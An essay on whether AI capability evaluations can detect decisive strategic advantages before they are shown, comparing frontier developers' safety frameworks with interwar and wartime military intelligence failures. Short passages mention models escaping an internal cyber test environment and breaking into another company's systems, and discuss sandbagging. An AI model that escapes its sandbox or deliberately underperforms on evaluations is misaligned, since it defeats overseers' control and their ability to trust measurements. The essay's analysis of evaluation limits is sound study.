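# Can capability evaluations detect decisive AI advantages before they are demonstrated?

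## What it means to detect an advantage before it is demonstrated

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, rather than what it tends to do. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests during development and before release. They take most care over dangerous-capability evaluations, which look for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with published policies that tie stronger safeguards to such abilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for three laws, California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

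A test covers only what someone thought to test. Suppose a model gives whoever controls it an advantage large enough to settle a conflict between states, and nobody notices until the conflict is over. Whether testing could have revealed the advantage in time depends partly on how the tests work and partly on what "decisive" and "before" mean.

### How an evaluation works

The procedure is easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026. It starts with a threat model, a written account of who could cause a harm, by what steps and with which capabilities. For biological weapons, OpenAI's threat model focuses on a "novice" with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological threat. Under the framework, an AI model is dangerous if it helps that person meaningfully more than the tools of 2021 would. OpenAI defines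 "severe" harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Experts then turn the account into tasks. OpenAI's biological tasks cover five stages, from the idea through acquisition to release, and include questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Other tasks check whether the model can use tools directly, for example to order materials online. All of these are proxies, because nobody lets the model help to make a real weapon, and the distance between proxy and harm can be large. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, cites two results that show how large. In one study, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 people worked in a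 real laboratory, and access to AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage work. Both results can be right. (The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it says little about those of late 2026.)

The next step is elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget and sometimes further training. A publicly released model refuses most questions about weapons, so OpenAI tests a variant that almost never refuses. It runs that variant at the highest settings, with its best software for letting a model use tools and work through many steps. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use existing models.

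The testers compare the score with a figure they set beforehand. A score above that figure suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds in each domain. "High" means the model makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and it requires safeguards before release. "Critical" means the model opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and it requires safeguards during development as well.

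People make the final decision, and the score is only one of the things they consider. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study by outside experts or in a laboratory. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the process.

GPT-6 Astra went through the last of these steps in under four weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, the company determined that Astra might have Critical ability in cybersecurity, and it tightened its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), automated benchmarks and expert-led attacks on well-protected software had settled whether it did by September 1. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days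 later, with strengthened protections. OpenAI had planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance in October 2024 and began to require an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. One reason it gave was that "predefined tests may miss emerging risks". However, an argument leaves more room for judgement than a score does, and Anthropic acknowledges that another actor's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from its own.

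Most of this testing happens inside the companies, though governments do some too. The UK AI Security Institute measures, among other things, the length of the cyber tasks a model can finish unaided. CSIS wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to coordinate tests comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. OpenAI promises outside evaluation when it judges that a model warrants deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on independent external testing.

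### What the developers look for

The three leading American developers track overlapping but different lists of dangers.

| Domain | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds: known weapons, novel weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under research | Tracked |
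| Cyberattack | No threshold of its own | Tracked | Tracked |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI acting against its overseers | Tracked | Under research | Tracked |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Tracked |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the widest list of dangers, while OpenAI has the most explicit rule for what goes on its list. A danger must be plausible, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt a test that closely tracks the potential for harm. This requirement is sensible for a company that needs to act on results, but it keeps any danger that nobody yet knows how to test off the main list, however grave it is. OpenAI keeps a second list for research on such dangers, but they do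 not get the same tests and thresholds.

The entry in these documents most relevant to a decisive advantage is Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic defines it by fields in which fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", and gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. For now, it will evaluate only the last of these four, because AI research suits the present strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess. This is reasonable, since AI that automates AI research could quickly bring on the other abilities. Still, none of the three companies has a threshold for, say, finding submarines or planning a campaign faster than an enemy can respond, though each of these is a dimension of advantage, meaning a kind of ability in which one side can be ahead.

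### What would make an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" their holder "to achieve complete world domination". Other writers use milder phrases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Taken literally, the three phrases are not equivalent, because a state can have robust military superiority and still be unable to dictate terms to everyone else. Mateusz nonetheless treats them as the same idea.

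*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, offers a working definition that is easier to test for than world domination. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, alone, stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance, and if it has the "plausible political will" to do so. This is broader than Bostrom's definition in one way, because the actor only has to hold its rivals back, not rule them, although pimpale expects the first to lead to the second. It is narrower in another way, because it excludes options the actor would never use. For example, a plague that spared only a chosen few might count as a decisive weapon for a terrorist group but not for a democracy.

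Under either definition, whether an advantage is decisive depends on the model, the actor who holds it and the rivals who must respond to it. In pimpale's analysis of nuclear deterrence, an attacker with a great technological lead is still deterred by the threat of retaliation unless the victim's leaders cannot or will not order it, the victim's weapons do not survive the first strike, or the attacker can absorb the blow or does not care about it. A model that locates every missile submarine at sea might therefore be decisive against a country that keeps its whole deterrent in submarines, but probably not against one that also has missiles on mobile launchers. The model's test score would be the same in both cases.

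As a rough historical parallel, the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet Mateusz counts all three interventions as failures. CSIS notes that AI can explain uranium enrichment but does not supply the centrifuges, so the same answer is worth little to a lone amateur and possibly a good deal to a state with a nuclear industry. A capability evaluation measures only the model, so judging whether the model would give someone an advantage also takes evidence about who would use it and in what circumstances. Whether AI could give any state a decisive lead is still disputed.

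### Three meanings of "before"

A test is itself a demonstration. If testers learn that a model can break into a hardened server by watching it do so, they have detected the ability before anyone used it outside testing, but not before it was demonstrated. Whether evaluations can detect an advantage early therefore depends on whether "early" means before the first demonstration or before the first use outside testing.

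In the most demanding sense, detecting an advantage before it is demonstrated means forecasting an ability before any model has it. Forecasters usually work from precursors, easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Google DeepMind's procedure includes a modest form of prediction, "alert thresholds" meant to go off when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Anthropic once tried to be more exact, with a safety margin expressed as a sixfold increase in scale between the models it tested and the danger level. It dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because it considered the science of evaluations "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the size of the margin.

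Discovery in testing is a weaker achievement, and it is the one developers designed their evaluations for. The ability already exists, but the developer learns of it before customers, criminals or armies do. OpenAI's rating of Astra is an example. Tests are less separate from real use than this approach requires. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. Tests can also be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

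The last form of detection is recognition in use, when someone grasps what an ability means after it is already in use but before it decides anything. Google DeepMind's monitoring of released models serves this purpose, as do the incident reports and recurring evaluations that CSIS recommends. How much time this leaves depends on the ability. pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which work as threats and so gain from being seen, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew of them. The holder of a covert capability has every reason to hide it until its first use can be decisive, which would leave little or no time to recognise it.

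### Four ways to miss

A warning can fail for different reasons, which call for different remedies. One is an unlisted capability, an ability that nobody was looking for. For example, a developer might test a new model on weapons, hacking and AI research, but not on whether it can work out the positions of warships from commercial weather data. A foreign navy could then be the first to discover that the model can do this.

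In cases of misjudged importance, people know about the ability but not what it would change. Suppose a model schedules freight a third faster than any earlier system, and its developer advertises this. An army then uses the model to move its divisions to a border in half the time the neighbouring state had planned for. Every score was correct and public. More testing of the model would not have helped, because people were mistaken about war.

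A misjudged level is a mistake about how strong a capability is or when it will arrive. For example, testers might track models' skill at designing new explosives year by year, predict that it will match that of the best chemists by 2031, and then see the next model reach that level in five months.

The remaining kind is the faulty test, which examines the right ability in a way that gives the wrong answer. For example, an evaluator might allow ten minutes of computing for each problem and record a failure on all of them, when the model would have solved most with a day of computing. In a milder, real case, Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. A model may also hold back on purpose, which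 researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research topic and proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability.

### Why compare AI with weapons

Armed forces have had to decide in peacetime which abilities would matter in the next war, with strong reasons to get it right and large budgets for finding out. The war then showed whether they had judged correctly. AI has no comparable record, because no advantage in AI has yet decided a conflict. The military record also covers all four kinds of miss, including misjudged importance, which tests of models can reveal very little about.

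The comparison has two main limits, one that makes detection easier for AI and one that makes it harder. The first is that a developer owns the model it is testing, whereas rivals hide their weapons. The developer can run the same test a thousand times, switch off the model's refusals and inspect its internal activity, which a general staff could not do with an enemy's torpedo. This should make detection easier, at least for the developer. A government judging a foreign company's unreleased model lacks that access, as an intelligence service does when it assesses a rival's weapons.

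The other limit makes detection harder because a general-purpose model can gain many abilities from a single round of training, including some its developers did not aim for. Developers find out which ones by testing the model, whereas the engineers who built radar knew they were building something to find aircraft. There are many more abilities to check than there were for any weapon, and no one has written a complete list of them.

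pimpale is more hopeful about the list. On this view AI will reach the easier technologies first, and those are mostly ones that people can already imagine. The example is H. G. Wells, who described atomic weapons in a novel of 1914, about thirty years before they existed. It is a striking case of prediction, but a single success means little without a count of the prophecies that failed and of the weapons that no novelist foresaw. Wells was also not the person who had to decide what to build.

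## Which decisive capabilities armed forces misjudged before wars

Between the two world wars, the United States posted officers to its embassies to report on foreign armed forces, and many of their reports survive. Historians can compare these reports with the capabilities those forces showed in the Second World War. The reports are probably the closest thing military history has to a set of capability evaluations whose accuracy can be checked.

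"Decisive" has a weaker sense here than in Bostrom's definition. None of the capabilities in this record let anyone dominate the world, and several belonged to the side that lost. Some decided battles, and one or two only seemed, before the war, likely to decide its outcome.

### What American attachés saw between the wars

*Uncovering Ways of War* (Mahnken 2002) uses formerly classified sources, mainly these attachés' reports, to establish what American intelligence knew about military innovation in Japan, Germany and Britain from 1918 to 1941. Its nine case studies start from innovations rather than surprises, so they include innovations the Americans understood as well as ones they missed.

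*A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003) describes mixed results from American intelligence on foreign militaries. American observers watched Japanese troops land in China, and what they learned influenced the design of American landing craft. Intelligence from Germany and Britain helped shape the doctrine and organisation of American tank forces. In Germany, talented attachés on good terms with German officers learned some closely held secrets, but American intelligence never properly understood German air doctrine or work on ballistic and cruise missiles. It did worst in Japan, because of secrecy and fixed ideas about what the Japanese could do. Earlier historians had called the whole effort ineffective, but Mahnken judges it less harshly, given how little money and how few people the services had.

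Forest distinguishes failures where intelligence services missed a new technology altogether from those where they collected accurate information but did not grasp its significance.

Mahnken finds three patterns in the cases. Intelligence services watch established weapons more readily than they search for new ones. They notice small improvements to weapons proven in war more readily than technology and doctrine that have never been used in combat. They also recognise innovation more easily in fields that their own armed forces are exploring than in fields those forces have ignored or rejected.

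AI developers may have similar habits, since most of the dangers they list are established. This is only an analogy, because Mahnken's evidence comes from attachés, not people who write tests for AI models.

Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, re-examined the attachés' files on Japan and found that the accuracy of their assessments depended heavily on access. In the 1920s the American naval attaché could send the Japanese Navy Ministry questions about its air service and get full answers. American visitors toured aircraft factories and talked to the designers, and their assessments of Japanese air power were accurate at every level. Access shrank during the 1930s. During an inspection of the Sasebo naval base in 1931, a Japanese officer still volunteered that the navy had trouble with its anti-fouling paint. After the next visit, in 1936, the attaché reported that he had learned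 nothing of value. From 1937, when war with China began, the Americans knew almost nothing about the technology and tactics of Japan's air services.

Pyke thinks secrecy was the main cause of the errors, whereas older histories blamed American racism. The timing supports Pyke, because condescending remarks about Japanese airmen already appear in the accurate reports of the 1920s. But prejudice still mattered. When evidence ran out, observers fell back on the old belief that Japan could only copy, or on mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival does things the way one's own side does.

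The table sets some American estimates of Japanese ships, all from Pyke's thesis, against what Japan had.

| Subject | American estimate | What Japan had |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers, 1927 | Correct, except for the speed of two ships | Three carriers |
| Speed of the battleship *Nagato*, 1936 | 25 knots, from intercepted signals | 25 knots |
| *Mogami*-class cruisers, 1941 | 8,500 tons, 6-inch guns | Almost 13,000 tons, 8-inch guns |
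| *Takao*-class cruisers, 1942 | Eight tubes for 21-inch torpedoes | Sixteen tubes for 24-inch torpedoes |
| *Yamato*-class battleships, 1944 | 45,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 64,000 tons, 18.1-inch guns |

The biggest of these errors, about *Yamato* and its sister ship, did the least harm, because both ships sat idle through the decisive years of the war and were eventually sunk by aircraft. The error about the *Mogami* class is more instructive, because the attaché correctly reported in April 1940 that Japan had given the ships 8-inch guns, based on sightings of two of them with the new guns. The Bureau of Ordnance, the office responsible for the US Navy's weapons, rejected his report because it believed the hull could not bear the weight. *Mogami* had burst its seams on trials in 1935, but the Japanese had since rebuilt it.

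### The Long Lance torpedo

The same bureau made a more damaging mistake about the Type 93 torpedo, which Americans later called the Long Lance. Japan expected to meet a larger American fleet and planned to wear it down with night torpedo attacks. The Type 93 burned its fuel in compressed oxygen instead of the usual compressed air, which gave it far more range and left hardly any wake, since there was no unburned nitrogen to bubble to the surface. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), it carried a 1,080-pound warhead and could travel 22 nautical miles at 35 knots. American ships usually fired their torpedoes from within five nautical miles.

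The British and American navies had experimented with oxygen torpedoes and essentially given them up as too dangerous. Japanese engineers also suffered accidental explosions, but they kept working from the early 1920s until the weapon entered service in 1935. This closely fits Mahnken's third pattern, because the officers who had to judge the Japanese torpedo belonged to a navy that had rejected the idea.

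In March 1937 the American naval attaché and his assistant visited Japan's main torpedo school and asked directly about torpedoes that left no visible track and torpedoes larger than 21 inches. The Japanese officers denied having trackless torpedoes and said larger ones would be too cumbersome for a destroyer. Japan had in fact been putting 24-inch torpedoes on its ships since the early 1920s. The Americans believed the answers, which agreed with what they already thought. By April 1940 so many sources were mentioning 24-inch torpedoes that the attaché urged Washington to take them seriously. The Office of Naval Intelligence did not accept that the torpedoes were 24 inches until April 1943.

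Pyke concludes from the files that the Americans never discovered the size of most of these torpedoes before the war, much less what they could do. According to Cox, however, a Japanese informant gave the attaché information on the oxygen torpedo itself in 1940. Naval intelligence passed it on as coming from an "impeccable source", but the Bureau of Ordnance dismissed it, arguing that Japan could not have built a better torpedo than America's and that compressed oxygen was too dangerous. Pyke works from archival records and Cox's short official account gives no references, so it is hard to say how much information Washington actually had. On either version, useful warnings arrived and people with the relevant expertise set them aside. Everybody knew that Japan had torpedoes, but the Americans misjudged how capable they were.

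The US Navy also misjudged the importance of Japan's night training, which American observers reported in 1934, 1935 and 1937. When the attaché suggested in 1934 that the Japanese might be well suited to night attacks, a reader of the report put a question mark beside the paragraph. The Navy went on teaching its destroyer captains to save their torpedoes for battleships, and in Pyke's account none of its exercises between the wars trained light forces to fight each other at night. Japanese ships also carried spare torpedoes and could reload in three to five minutes. The Americans overlooked this and miscounted the torpedo tubes, so they underestimated by more than half how many torpedoes these ships could fire in a battle.

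Off Guadalcanal in 1942, American ships held their course while firing their guns because their crews believed they were out of torpedo range. At Savo Island that August, the Allies lost four heavy cruisers and 1,023 men. Cox counts seven American cruisers, nine destroyers and the abandoned carrier *Hornet* as victims of the Japanese Type 93 torpedo over the whole war, with more than 3,100 American sailors dead. The American navy's fighting forces learned how the weapon performed only in 1943, after they recovered intact examples.

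### How shallow a harbour could be

A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges before it rises to running depth, so in shallow water it hits the bottom. In November 1940 British aircraft torpedoed Italian battleships in Taranto harbour. Within days Admiral Harold Stark, the US Navy's Chief of Naval Operations, wrote that the attack had increased his already great concern for the fleet at Pearl Harbor.

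On February 15, 1941, Stark sent the Pacific Fleet his staff's conclusions in a letter preserved as the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941). The staff assumed that an attacker would need at least 75 feet of water to drop torpedoes and would prefer 150. The British had dropped theirs in 84 to 90 feet at Taranto. Because Pearl Harbor was about 45 feet deep, the staff saw limited need for nets to protect the ships. The nets then available were also heavy and slow to lay, and with their moorings they took up about 200 yards of a crowded anchorage.

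As commander of the Pacific Fleet, Kimmel (1941) wrote in *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor* that he wanted no nets until somebody had developed a light one. The congressional report *Pearl Harbor Attack* records that Admiral Bloch, who commanded the naval district, also advised against nets, citing the water depth of 45 feet as one reason.

Stark's letter contained a clue that the 75-foot rule was wrong. It described the French battleship *Richelieu* at Dakar as an extreme example of protection, lying behind double nets even though the water there was "very shallow". The French used nets because British aircraft had attacked *Richelieu* there with torpedoes in July 1940, dropping them where the charted depth was seven fathoms, or 42 feet.

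The navy withdrew the rule four months later, in a letter of June 13, 1941 (Navy Department, *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). Admiral Royal Ingersoll wrote that American and British torpedoes sometimes dived considerably less than 75 feet, so nobody could assume that a ship at anchor was safe at any particular depth. But he added that an attack in 60 feet or more was "much more likely". Kimmel's headquarters in Hawaii received a copy and could have read it as a warning or a reassurance. The harbour stayed without nets.

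The Japanese could not yet launch torpedoes from aircraft in shallow water either. In exercises in 1939, their torpedoes had stuck in the mud. In the summer of 1941, according to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum (2015), pilots were flying as low as 33 feet and as slowly as 115 miles an hour, with wheels and flaps down, and the torpedoes still plunged about 66 feet. They went too deep because they rolled in the air. A torpedo that lands upright can steer its nose up as soon as it touches the water, but one that has rolled steers sideways or deeper. Japanese engineers had small gyroscope-driven fins that kept the torpedo upright underwater. To control roll in the air as well, they covered the fins with wooden sleeves that had thirty times the area and broke off on impact.

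Test drops in September brought the plunge down to about 39 feet, and by early November the selected pilots could usually keep it to 33. In a last trial of three drops, two succeeded and the third went into the mud. The final batch of torpedoes reached the fleet two days before it sailed. (Popular accounts often credit the large wooden tail fins. Navy Times' *The ordnance that made the attack on Pearl Harbor so devastating* (2024) names both sets of fins. The museum argues that the tail fins dated from about 1937 and only stopped the torpedo from wobbling in flight.)

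In 1944 the Navy Court of Inquiry found that torpedoes had done by far the most damage to ships at Pearl Harbor. It excused the misjudgement by arguing that, until Japan carried out such an attack, the best professional opinion in the United States and Britain was that it was impracticable. That excuse is too generous, given Dakar and Ingersoll's letter. But even a spy with perfect access to Japanese test results in February 1941 would have confirmed that the harbour was safe. The estimate described the technology of the time fairly well, but the navy treated it as a limit on what anyone could do by the end of the year. OpenAI's practice of treating test results as a lower bound guards against this error, provided the people who read the results remember that they are a lower bound.

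Japan also decided late how to use its carriers. American observers knew a good deal about the ships themselves, but William Puleston, a former head of naval intelligence, still expected Japanese carrier aviation to trail noticeably behind America's. Observers could not have reported how Japan would use the carriers before Japanese officers had decided. Those officers began to draft a doctrine in 1939, brought the carrier divisions together in one fleet in April 1941 and settled the doctrine's final form that September, only months before war with the United States.

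### The V-2 and Enigma

In 1943 the British had agents' reports and aerial photographs of large rockets at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. The leading British rocket experts were familiar with weapons that burned cordite, a solid propellant, inside a heavy steel case, and they calculated that such a rocket would have to weigh many tens of tons to reach London. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, found a rocket that heavy so implausible that he suspected a hoax to hide something else.

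The V-2 rocket burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, weighed about 13 tons at launch and carried roughly a ton of explosive. By the time it first struck London in September 1944, British scientific intelligence had worked out its approximate size, partly from the wreckage of a test rocket that had come down in Sweden.

This test was a calculation with sound arithmetic but a wrong assumption about fuel. It misled believers as well as doubters, since those who accepted that the rocket existed expected a warhead several times too large. Some engineers in Britain were experimenting with liquid fuel at the time, but their knowledge reached the people doing the calculation too late.

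The German navy's reviews of Enigma, its cipher machine, failed in a similar way. Several times during the war, for instance after the Royal Navy sank several German supply ships in the summer of 1941, naval signals officers investigated whether the enemy was reading their messages. They always found another explanation, such as captured documents, radio direction-finding or treachery. German specialists understood that someone could break Enigma in principle, but they did not believe that anyone would put in the labour and machinery to do it day after day. The British had built electromechanical machines to do this, starting from the work of Polish mathematicians who had first broken the army's version in the winter of 1932–33.

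Among these cases, the German position with Enigma most resembles that of an AI developer, because the Germans owned the machine and could study it for as long as they liked. They tested it against the attacks they considered realistic. The British, meanwhile, worked hard to hide their advantage, for example by sending reconnaissance aircraft to "find" ships whose positions the codebreakers already knew. The German navy's most useful step was adding a fourth rotor to the U-boats' machines in February 1942, even though its reviews had declared the system safe. The change shut the British out of that traffic for most of the year.

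### Egypt's missiles in 1973

When Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal in October 1973, its infantry carried Soviet guided missiles that could destroy tanks, and mobile anti-aircraft missiles covered the crossing. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) lists the war as a surprise attack. The timing was a greater shock than the missiles. Israeli intelligence knew that Egypt had both kinds.

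Israeli commanders had not worked out how these missiles would affect their own way of fighting, which relied on tanks advancing with little infantry and on an air force that could strike almost at will. On October 8 an Israeli armoured counterattack failed with heavy losses. Israel lost about a hundred aircraft in the war, most of them to ground defences. The commanders' mistake was almost entirely about how much the missiles mattered, so a better estimate of their range or accuracy would have helped only a little.

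The advantage was also brief. Within about ten days, the Israelis had brought up infantry and artillery to support their tanks and had crossed the canal themselves. Their ground troops then destroyed anti-aircraft missile sites that the air force had suffered heavy losses attacking. Anyone who concluded on October 9 that tanks and strike aircraft were obsolete would also have been wrong.

### Weapons that people overrated

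The errors so far have mostly been underestimates, but the bomber is a major exception because the British overestimated it. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, then the dominant figure in the British government, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Later in the decade, British planners feared some 600,000 deaths from two months of bombing. German bombing and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain in the whole war.

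The US Army's airmen believed that heavily armed bombers could fly deep into Germany by day and defend themselves. *The Danger of Technological Surprise* (Crane, 2022) lists as one of the war's surprises that bombers could not achieve decisive results with acceptable losses unless fighters escorted them. On October 14, 1943, the Americans sent 291 bombers to attack the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt and lost 60. They then stopped raids this deep until early 1944, when long-range fighters could escort the bombers.

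The belief had been reasonable at first. Around 1932 a modern bomber was about as fast as the fighters sent to intercept it, and there was no radar to direct them. Both facts changed within a few years, but the doctrine, like the rule about 75 feet of water, was an estimate that nobody had updated.

The bomber also fits Mahnken's patterns badly. They imply that people would neglect independent bombing, because it was new and largely unproven. Air forces instead overrated it, probably because their claim to be a separate service depended on it. So the patterns seem better at predicting where armed forces will look than whether they will overrate or underrate what they find.

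Some overestimates were of weapons or programmes that did not exist. Around 1941 American files contained many reports, labelled reliable, of new Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns. One British report included a sketch from an informant at the Yokosuka dockyard. Japan had never designed such ships. According to Pyke, the Americans ordered six large cruisers to counter them, and the Japanese naval staff ordered large cruisers of its own when it learned of this. In 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that American forces found no evidence of them after the invasion. An evaluation regime tuned never to miss a danger would produce more harmful mistakes like these.

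### Judgements that held up

The attachés were wrong about torpedoes, but Pyke finds that American assessments of Japan's industry and strategic position, including theirs, stayed highly accurate throughout the period. These assessments led to the conclusion that Japan could not win a long war of attrition against the United States. Because the Americans planned to fight that kind of war, Pyke argues that these judgements mattered far more than the errors about weapons, which added to the shock of the early defeats but were not the main cause of those defeats.

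Japan's industrial weakness was easier to judge correctly, probably because steel output and access to oil change slowly and are difficult to conceal, whereas a torpedo can be hidden in a dockyard. But Pyke, citing the historian Douglas Ford, notes that American confidence about this weakness, though justified, made it easier to dismiss what the Japanese navy could do.

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier, made the best-known forecast to come true in a six-volume study of future war published in 1898. He argued that magazine rifles, smokeless powder and quick-firing artillery had made attacks across open ground suicidal. He predicted that armies would dig in, neither side could win decisively, and the war would become a contest of economic endurance ending in famine, bankruptcy and the collapse of the social order. This was a good description of the Western Front sixteen years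 later.

Bloch was wrong in his final conclusion that states could not sustain such a war for long, and that it had therefore become impossible except as a form of suicide. The governments of 1914 secured enough money, food and obedience to fight for more than four years, although three of the empires collapsed. The general staffs also had some evidence against him. In 1904 and 1905 they had watched Japanese infantry take entrenched Russian positions with terrible losses, and many officers concluded that determined troops could still take such positions.

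Every army in Europe owned the weapons that Bloch wrote about and knew their ranges and rates of fire. Bloch had no better data on the rifle than the officers did. He correctly judged its importance, which they misjudged, because he thought through what would happen when both sides had rifles and could dig trenches.

### How often surprise really happens

These cases cannot show that armed forces usually misjudge which capabilities matter, because most of the cases are famous for having surprised someone.

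Suppose intelligence services assess 100 foreign capabilities in peacetime and get 90 right. Historians write about eight of the ten failures, because these led to deaths and inquiries, and about five of the 90 successes. Failures then make up 62% of the 13 published cases, although the true rate is 10%. If the services had been wrong about half of the 100, historians who chose their cases differently could have produced much the same list. These figures are invented, but they show why readers can learn almost nothing from a list of surprises about how often services fail, unless they also know how likely a success was to be included.

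Crane's list of such cases includes, besides the bomber, the Long Lance, the German 88-millimetre gun and the MiG-15, a Soviet jet that appeared over Korea in November 1950 and within a year had forced American bombers to stop flying by day. Crane writes that nobody had thought the Soviet Union and its allies could build it. Crane concludes from such cases that technological surprise will happen and that armed forces should keep redundant capabilities as a buffer. The examples do not establish how common surprises are, but the advice is sensible even if they are rare, as long as they do serious harm.

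Langan Riekhof and Lin derive their criteria for a strategic surprise from a review of past surprises, including the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, which came years earlier than the United States had estimated. They find, for instance, that decision makers had often ignored warnings or been busy with something else. But officials are always busy and ignoring some warnings, most of which come to nothing. Testing whether inattention predicts surprise would require knowing how inattentive officials were in years without a surprise.

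Mahnken's study is better because it includes successes, and Pyke's is better still in one respect because it covers everything the attachés reported, including cruisers that did not exist. Neither gives a rate that can be applied to another field. Mahnken's nine cases are too few. If, hypothetically, four of the nine had been failures, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 14% and 79%, even if the cases were a random sample, which they are not. They are also all real innovations, so they can show how often American intelligence recognised a real innovation but not how often it raised false alarms.

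The cases do show that competent people with strong reasons to be right can make certain errors. An office of torpedo experts can reject a true report about a torpedo, and a navy can review its own cipher machine repeatedly and miss that the enemy is reading its messages. One well-documented example is enough to show that such an error is possible, whether or not the example is famous.

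## What peacetime trials and war games revealed and concealed

American attachés had to judge Japanese weapons from a distance, but armed forces could test their own. They fired weapons at targets, held exercises between opposing fleets and played out whole wars on paper. These trials and games resemble capability evaluations more closely than the attachés' reports do, because the people running them had to choose a question, set the conditions and interpret the results.

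### The bombing of the *Ostfriesland*

In July 1921 American aircraft sank the *Ostfriesland*, a battleship that Germany had surrendered after the First World War, about 70 miles off Virginia. Brigadier General William Mitchell of the Army Air Service had been arguing publicly that aircraft could sink battleships, as part of his campaign for an independent air force. The Navy wanted to learn how bombs of different sizes damage a hull.

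*The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921), by the naval officer who commanded the aircraft, describes the attack bomb by bomb. The crews started with small bombs and moved up to larger ones, and inspectors boarded the ship between attacks. On the first day, 13 bombs of up to 600 pounds hit the ship and did little harm, but others burst in the water alongside and started leaks. Three hits with 1,000-pound bombs the next morning did no vital damage either. The Army then dropped seven 2,000-pound bombs. All missed, but their explosions beside and beneath the hull sank the ship within 22 minutes.

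The *Ostfriesland* lay at anchor in good weather, with no crew to pump out water, no guns firing and no fighters overhead. The bombers flew low, and a line of destroyers marked their route. The chief of the Army Air Service said the real lesson was that a bomb could sink a battleship. Naval officers replied that under war conditions the ship would have survived almost unharmed, according to *Bombs and Battleships* (The Press, 1921). In August the Joint Army and Navy Board declared that the tests "do not prove that the battleship is obsolete", as quoted in *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete* (JFK+50, 2021).

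Both sides could claim victory because the result fitted both positions. Johnson wrote that the Navy already knew an aircraft could sink any ship by bombing it persistently. Bombing an anchored hulk left open whether aircraft could sink a ship that moved, shot back and had a crew to repair it.

A harder test about three weeks earlier had disappointed the spectators because nothing exploded. Thirteen seaplanes had to find the old battleship *Iowa*, which was zigzagging slowly under radio control somewhere off the coast, and drop dummy bombs on it from twice the height of the other attacks. They found it and scored two hits with 80 bombs, compared with 16 hits from 64 bombs on the *Ostfriesland*. Johnson argued that a ship of the *Ostfriesland*'s size would have taken 15 hits. That estimate seems high, since the *Ostfriesland* had only about twice the *Iowa*'s deck area. Mitchell had declined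 to take part, saying the exercise was meaningless without live bombs.

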